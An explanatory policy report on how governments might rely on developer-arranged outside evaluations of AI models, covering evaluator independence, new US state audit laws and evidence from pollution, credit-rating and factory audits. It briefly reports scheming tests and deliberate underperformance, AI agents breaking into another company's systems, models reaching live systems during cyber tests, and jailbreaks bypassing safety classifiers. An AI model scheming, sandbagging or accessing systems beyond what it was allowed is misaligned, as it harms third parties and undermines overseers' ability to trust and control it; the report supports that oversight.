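# Government reliance on third-party AI evaluations arranged by developers

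## What developer-arranged evaluations are and what it means to rely on them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hire or invite outside organisations to test their models and review their safety practices. The findings appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and often in separate reports by the outside organisations. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding the practice, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Governments also test these models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and often look for the same dangers. An official who reads a favourable outside finding in a system card therefore has to decide whether to skip the government's own test, run a smaller one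 or run it in full.

For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran biology tests on GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and handed over its final report on 13 November. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening meant to catch dangerous sequences in DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused every such request.

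The same report also found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of dangerous biology requests when OpenAI's production classifiers were turned off. These classifiers are separate filters that block such requests before the model has to rely on its own training to refuse them. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of the requests without the filters. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that also refused everything without them. An official could conclude that the specialists had been thorough and look no further, or could decide that the government's own test is still worth running because SecureBio warned that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) might bypass the classifiers.

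A government relies on a third-party evaluation when it uses the evaluator's finding in place of work it would otherwise do itself. How much reliance is sensible depends a good deal on what the evaluator did.

### What the outsiders do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work. In one of them, independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own claim about a capability or a risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged such tests on long-running autonomous work, laboratory planning, offensive cybersecurity and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity tested versions with and without safety mitigations. Several other teams could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes on the way to an answer, which might show them that a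 model was underperforming on purpose.

In a methodology review, external experts assess a developer's testing without running new tests themselves. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for that, so OpenAI asked external reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks and recommend changes. It adopted some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. A reader who skims a system card and sees that external experts reviewed an evaluation could easily assume they ran it.

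In OpenAI's remaining form, subject-matter experts probe the model. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This adds practical knowledge that a fixed set of questions lacks, but it yields structured opinion, which is harder for another team to reproduce than a benchmark score.

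The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside work by its purpose instead:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment. Outsiders may rerun its tests, review its methods or trace the argument from its evidence to its conclusion that a model is safe.
- Robustness work approaches the same safety claim by a different route, either with the outsiders' own tests or with deliberate attacks on the safeguards.
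- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or extra hands for its internal testing.

These purposes support different inferences. Suppose outsiders rerun a developer's test of pathogen knowledge and get the same score. The score is probably right, but the test may still measure general microbiology and be weak evidence of anyone's ability to build a weapon. A methodology review can catch that flaw, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that such a review will miss errors that emerge only when the test runs. Robustness work comes closest to a second source of evidence, and agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they used different methods. Supplementation adds the least independent evidence, so a government should generally treat it as the developer's own testing, done with outside expertise.

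### Who does the work

A fairly small group of organisations does most of the prominent work. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It tests models before release and reviews developers' risk reports, including several of Anthropic's. Apollo Research, best known for tests of scheming, ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. It began as a nonprofit project and is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) announced outside investors and a separate product arm along with the change. SecureBio covers biological misuse. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how AI models behave. Irregular tests offensive cybersecurity. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, against 34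 for its predecessor, which was the assessment's clearest sign of a jump in ability. Larger commercial firms also do evaluations. For example, the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen assesses AI systems for its clients.

The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. The UK, the US and the EU also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on common evaluation methods. Its other seven members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network's guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), starts from the view that governments and businesses will need such evaluators to adopt AI well.

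Public and private evaluation overlap. METR receives funding from the UK institute and has a technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office. Developers also publish government findings in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on external evaluations by the UK institute and one on Apollo Research's work. An official reading that card may find a colleague's results within a page or two of a private organisation's, and the reasons for relying on each differ.

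### Four relations to the developer

An outside evaluator can stand in one of four relations to the company whose model it tests.

Some third-party assessors are paid contractors. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and never makes payment depend on the result. It calls the assessor "Supplier" in the contract excerpts it has published.

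An unpaid invited evaluator takes no fee but still depends on the developer for access. METR, the best-known example, has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the unit of text. It uses these tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. An unpaid evaluator may therefore still receive something of value from developers.

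An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders would normally see a finished version. However, arrangements called "embedded" vary widely in how much access they give. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as much more restrictive.

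An outside evaluator tests the publicly available model without asking anyone's permission. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) is an example. BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts for measuring whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones, and SecureBio now runs it repeatedly on models from ten developers. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57%. Tests done before launch could not have recorded this change. However, an outsider generally cannot get a version with the safeguards removed, and so may learn that a model refuses without learning what it could do if it didn't.

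These labels apply to individual pieces of work rather than to organisations. For example, SecureBio was testing GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's permission in the same weeks it was running BioTIER on released models. A government evaluator who permanently classifies an organisation as "independent" will sometimes misjudge its findings, in either direction.

### Degrees of reliance

A government evaluator can choose how far to rely on a report, and the choices differ in how much of its own work it gives up.

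| Degree of reliance | What the government still does | What happens if the outside finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A lead to follow up | Its full test; the finding only suggests where to look | It wastes some effort |
| Corroboration | Its full test, followed by a comparison of results | It becomes too confident in a result it obtained itself, or doubts a sound one |
| Replacement of part of its test | The parts that the outside work left open or that matter most | The error enters one part of its assessment |
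| Replacement of all of its test | No testing of its own on that question | The error becomes its own conclusion |

A government could use the SecureBio report in all four ways. The low refusal rate in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good lead, and government testers might begin by trying to defeat the classifiers and seeing what the model does once the classifiers fail. For corroboration, they would run their own refusal test on the released model and compare the result with SecureBio's 100%. For partial replacement, they might accept the capability scores, such as the roughly 61% that an early version achieved on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%, and save the government's own specialists for jailbreaks. For full replacement, they would settle the biology question based on the report alone.

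Partial replacement looks the most attractive of these, since it saves effort on the measurements that are easiest to check and keeps the government's people on the ones that depend on an attacker's ingenuity. But the choice applies to individual findings about a specific version of the model. In one report, the benchmark score may deserve full reliance and the claim about safeguards no more than a second look. OpenAI sent SecureBio updated launch candidates eleven days after the first ones, so the preliminary refusal figures then described a version that OpenAI had replaced.

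### Independence and competence

An evaluator is independent in fact when the developer's interests do not influence what it tests, how it reads the results or what it reports. It is independent in appearance when a well-informed observer would have no good reason to doubt this. An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. It may judge a model honestly despite connections to the developer that raise doubts, or it may have no visible connections and still soften part of its report because it hopes to be invited back.

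In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. None of this shows that the investigation was biased. But some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies, while companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to the job. A government evaluator cannot ignore the appearance of a conflict of interest, because it will have to defend its decision to people who were not involved,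 but it would be wrong to treat suspicion as evidence about the quality of the work.

Three features of developer-arranged work threaten independence in fact: payment, access and control over publication. Evaluators that need repeat business from developers have an incentive to produce favourable assessments, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. The developer also decides which models and documents the evaluator sees, and may not offer them again after an unwelcome report. A developer with a say over the text can keep a finding from readers, and OpenAI's published contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing.

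Evaluators also need to be competent, because even an independent one can run a bad test. Much depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without effective elicitation an evaluation can significantly misjudge a model, for instance by missing abilities that it does not display under default settings. In a test of dangerous capabilities, missing such abilities makes the model seem safer than it is, just as it would if the evaluator had shaded the result to please a client.

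Tests can also go wrong through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the live systems of other organisations. It attributed them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, its evaluation partner, that left test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A declaration of financial interests would not have caught that mistake, because finding it required someone to look at how the test was set up.

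## Where laws and official agreements call for outside evaluators

Most of the evaluations described so far took place because a developer wanted or agreed to them. Lawmakers have begun to require some outside checks, but the laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 let the developer choose and pay the outside body, and neither state gets an automatic right to the full findings. An official may still be inclined to trust a finding more when a law required the evaluation.

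### What each law asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accompanies the EU AI Act and applies to the developers that sign it. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", which leaves developers to find the evaluators. The Code allows exceptions, so when a signatory's system card reports no external evaluation, an official should ask which exception the company is using. Because the requirement covers tests of the model itself, the Code is more relevant than the American laws to the evaluations reported in system cards.

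Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's memo *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

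The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. The auditor checks whether the developer did these things and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so a developer could promise very little, do only that, and pass its audit. An Illinois audit might confirm to a government evaluator that promised biology tests took place, but it would not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

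California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, the state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Developers don't have to use an IVO.

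AB 1405, the other California law, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Many of the tests in system cards probably fall outside this definition. For example, when SecureBio tested how often GPT-6.2 Astra refused dangerous requests, it measured the model's behaviour rather than OpenAI's compliance with a Californian statute. Officials can therefore infer little from whether an evaluator like SecureBio appears on the register.

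Section 47 of Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and a policy institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 2 June (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's summary of an earlier, similar provision (2026) gives the aim as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

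The Illinois and California statutes answer the main questions about independence as follows.

| Law | Who chooses the outside body | Who pays | What independence requires | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | A redacted copy of the audit report |
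| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an IVO; the state decides who qualifies as one | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The IVO doesn't depend on the company's management or operations, and the company doesn't control its conclusions | An annual report on the IVO's methods, governance and funding |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit, from among registered auditors | The audited company may pay reasonable compensation | The auditor has no relationship likely to impair its objectivity and doesn't audit its own work | The auditor's registration details and any reports of misconduct |

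### Choice and payment

Illinois and California both let the assessed company pay the evaluator, and Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result. The ban stops a developer from buying a favourable audit outright, but it does little about the evaluator's hope of being hired again, the incentive that worries Thurnherr and colleagues. It also changes little for a company like OpenAI, which already pays assessors regardless of their results.

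The Illinois audit is annual, so a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can look for another auditor the next year. The audit provisions set no minimum term for an auditor and don't require the developer to explain a change. An official reading an Illinois audit should therefore find out who did the previous one and, if the developer changed auditors, ask why. Lawmakers could have made evaluators less dependent on their clients through pooled funding or by having the government assign evaluators, but neither state did either.

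Illinois also doesn't license its auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to designate auditors. In practice the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent. California's SB 813 has a better process, in which the agency will examine an applicant's qualifications, benchmarks and methods before designating it. The agency can also end a designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. But no company has to use an IVO, so a developer that finds the designated ones too strict can use a different evaluator or none at all.

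### Definitions of independence

The Illinois rule depends on the meaning of "financial interest", which the Act does not define. Shares in the developer would surely count. It is less clear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, would also count and so disqualify organisations like METR from doing Illinois audits.

Illinois handles personal ties mainly through disclosure. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. If an auditor were married to someone on the board of the developer's foundation, the report would probably have to mention it. The developer may redact trade secrets, material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and material protected by other laws. A conflict of interest doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, so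 officials can reasonably expect that part of the report to be unredacted.

California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules, although legislators weakened them as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply to the company as soon as the audit is finished.

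The rule about past employment also became narrower. The earlier version disqualified any auditor the company had employed in the previous 12 months, whereas the final law excludes only people who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. People often move between developers and evaluators, and Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left to work at METR. Under a rule like California's, someone who made that move could immediately help audit Anthropic, provided the audit covered a part of the company they had not worked on. That may be a fair compromise when so few people have the necessary skills, but a government evaluator may want a stricter rule for findings it plans to rely on.

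AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and it sends complaints about them to the state's accountancy board to investigate. Two registered auditors may therefore have met different tests of independence, and an official would need to check which test each one met.

SB 813 raises a harder problem for embedded assessors because one of its criteria is that an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company, and an embedded assessor can't work without the developer's systems and staff. The California agency will have to decide how much of this support an IVO can accept before it counts as dependent. If the agency reads the criterion strictly, it could exclude the assessors who can see the most of a developer's internal practices.

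### What the government gets to see

An Illinois auditor sees much more than the state does. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, although it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and to the attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the redactions still apply.

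The developer makes the redactions itself. It must describe and justify them as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep an unredacted copy of the report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain unredacted reports sometimes, because the Act exempts any that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. But the audit provisions give officials no right to demand them. A government evaluator elsewhere, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would have only the public version unless the developer offered more.

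Developers must also send the Illinois emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They could be valuable because outsiders rarely learn much about internal use, but they come from the developer, not an independent evaluator.

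California's AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe its limitations, including anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. The law requires the auditor to give this report only to the audited company. The auditor must keep supporting documents for at least ten years, and the state can seek information when it investigates alleged misconduct, but it does not routinely receive the findings. If a developer wants a government to rely on a Californian audit, the government should ask for the complete section on limitations before agreeing.

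The annual report that an IVO files under SB 813 won't contain findings about particular companies either. It covers the IVO's standards and methods, and any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. An official could use it to judge the IVO but would still need the separate report on the model. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and give the body that designates IVOs the full findings, including confidential material.

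Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under one of the law's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Government evaluators could sensibly treat outside findings in the same way. The law also directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, which avoids duplicated work. But one mistaken audit could then satisfy several authorities, each of which might be reassured by the others' acceptance.

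### Federal proposals and voluntary promises

Two federal proposals would give the US government more control over who conducts evaluations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also proposes assessments twice a year, with CAISI, the US government's own evaluator, as the main licensing body. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation through October 2026 lists neither proposal as enacted.

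Under the June draft, CAISI would assess evaluators before they started work, as well as evaluating models itself. Other governments might then reasonably give some weight to a CAISI licence, depending on how strict its criteria are. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This could make evaluators more willing to report bad news about a wealthy company, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work, so maintaining standards would depend more on the threat of losing a licence. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so Congress could change the rules before the first one takes place.

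Anthropic has circulated a different draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled biological attack that could kill 50 or more people. If evaluators missed a danger, officials might lack the grounds to act on it, so the government would have a strong reason to keep running its own tests.

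The White House would rather have the AI industry police itself than make evaluation mandatory, and its current framework for AI is voluntary, Curi reports. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies understand what the framework requires, that they "need to come to a consensus on what they want", and that they are free to hold back their own models if they think the situation is dire. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed the companies' voluntary efforts at transparency but did not think their goodwill was enough. State legislators have cited federal inaction as a reason to pass their own laws. In his office's press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Jerry McNerney, the California state senator who wrote SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

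Companies have also made voluntary promises. Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues recount. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the approach. These statements may well lead to better evaluations than a minimal law would. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever it chooses, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Officials should give no credit for a promised assessment until they can read the report and the terms on which the evaluators worked.

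### How far governments trust evaluations

The Illinois and California laws place duties on developers and auditors. They don't direct government evaluators to accept an outside finding in place of their own test, so an official who wants to skip a test has to justify the decision on other grounds.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. This applied to evaluations by governments as well as by private organisations. The institute still considered outside evaluations useful for checking companies' claims and finding weaknesses in their safeguards. The field moves fast, and the institute's view may have changed since.

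According to the same document, the institute chose its testing priorities partly to avoid duplicating others' work, and focused on areas where a government has special expertise. This is a limited way of taking outside work into account, because leaving a topic to others doesn't commit the government to their conclusions.

National security is the clearest case where outside evaluation may fall short. The AI Security Institute pointed out that determining how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. State-backed evaluators can use such information to design their tests. A private evaluator without it could run a well-designed test of the wrong scenario, and readers would be unable to tell from its report.

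The institute's own testing plan suggests that a good benchmark result from an outside evaluator might replace the first stage of a government's testing. The institute planned to begin with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or a week or two including quality checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results would lead to more manual work and, in the most serious cases, several weeks of testing by experts. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and said it was still an open question whether quick tests would miss dangers that slower ones would catch. A government that used an outside benchmark result to replace the later stages too would be giving it more weight than the institute gave its own quick tests.

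## What other industries show about inspectors paid by those they inspect

Under the Illinois law, a developer picks its own auditor and can pay for the audit. Other industries have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured how the arrangement affects the findings of pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and factory inspectors. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers compared auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same factories' pollution.

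### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system had good safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

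Even so, regulators, auditors and plant operators all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy an audit report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new arrangement for two years and left the rest under the existing one.

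| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiable; about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees with the auditor's accuracy |

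The researchers called the repeat measurements back-checks. Near the end of the second year, they also sent engineers to some of the plants under the ordinary arrangement. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen.

Those visits showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particulates (fine solid and liquid matter in the air), auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

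The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Working under the new arrangement made these firms 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied. For a government evaluator, an organisation's good record under one contract is therefore only limited evidence of how it will behave under another.

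Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

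The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The plants that cut their pollution were those far above the limits, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to expect that someone would act on them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new arrangement got random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately. The parts also probably depend on one another. If auditors had received a higher fee without back-checks, they could have pocketed the extra money. If they had faced back-checks but still needed plants to choose them, a reputation for leniency would still have helped them get work. Random assignment at the old prices would have left them too little money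 to do the work.

The evidence about the reward for accuracy is weaker. The reward began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new arrangement, relative to the others. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have contributed. If a government pooled the payments for AI evaluations but still let developers choose their evaluators, it would be using an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment did not test.

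### Bond ratings

Credit ratings make it easier to isolate the effect of who pays the inspector. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Because the researchers used Moody's ratings as a benchmark, they could rule out safer bonds as the explanation for the rise.

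The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which was for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had become more generous in general, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

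Higher ratings may still be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. Both studies could be right, since an agency may favour its clients and still know more about them than outsiders do. Invited AI evaluators also get access that outsiders don't, so a government that ignored everyone with ties to developers would lose some of the best-informed findings.

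Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't reliably produce better credit ratings either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones may also have its own bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that it tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This could suit investors who want the extra income but would have to hold more capital against a lower-rated bond.

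Ties other than fees can matter too. Two shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated the bonds of important companies in which they had invested more favourably than S&P did, according to Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*

### Factory audits

Many multinational companies hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labour, wages and safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, hundreds of workers died in a fire there, some trapped behind locked exits.

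*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits by one large auditing company, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap.

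This effect looks much smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps partly because the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory probably had less chance to shop for a lenient auditor. But the two studies measured different things. Nobody back-checked the factory audits, so Short and colleagues could count the violations that auditors reported but not the ones they missed.

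The study also found that the choice of people mattered:

- Teams reported 4% fewer violations if a member had audited the same factory before.
- Teams with better-trained members reported more violations. Seven extra training courses for the best-trained member went with about one more violation per audit, while a graduate degree made no clear difference.
- Teams reported more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the auditing company, but the gains shrank with each extra year.
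- All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones.

The researchers suggest that returning auditors may focus on problems they already know about or become too friendly with managers. Experience in the job was useful, but familiarity with a particular factory seems to have made auditors less likely to report problems there. An official reading an AI evaluation could therefore ask how much training the testers had and whether they had assessed the developer before.

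### The case for paid inspectors

Defenders of financial auditing argue that the market can keep a paid inspector honest. An accounting firm with many clients can survive losing one, but after a scandal it could lose the trust that makes its signature worth buying. People who relied on a bad audit could also sue the firm.

Some evidence supports the argument about reputation. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they accept that auditors have better incentives when a few firms dominate a market. A theoretical paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, argues that concern for reputation keeps credit ratings sound. Bonsall's findings are the best empirical support because they are based on comparing ratings with later defaults.

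The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings, partly on the record of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Even among mortgage-backed securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ratings. This shows that the agencies could rank securities, but investors also need to know whether top-rated securities are as safe as the rating implies. An AI evaluator could similarly rank five models correctly by danger and still underestimate how dangerous all five are.

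Reputation has also failed in some markets. It did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets don't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. In 2002, Congress put auditors of American public companies under a body that decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The record of American financial auditing since then therefore can't show what reputation would achieve alone.

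Carbon offsets are a discouraging example. Companies compensate for their emissions by funding projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere, and the developers of those projects choose and pay the auditors. Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to significantly overstate their benefits, all registered with Verra, the largest registry of voluntary offsets. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of Verra's approved auditors that were still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects.

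The researchers deliberately chose bad projects, so this figure doesn't measure how often auditors get things wrong. A firm that audits many projects is also more likely to have approved a bad one. Still, the figure suggests that the problem went well beyond a few rogue firms. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles calls rejecting a project "potentially fatal" for an auditor. Hundreds of auditing firms work in this market, so a disappointed developer can easily look for another.

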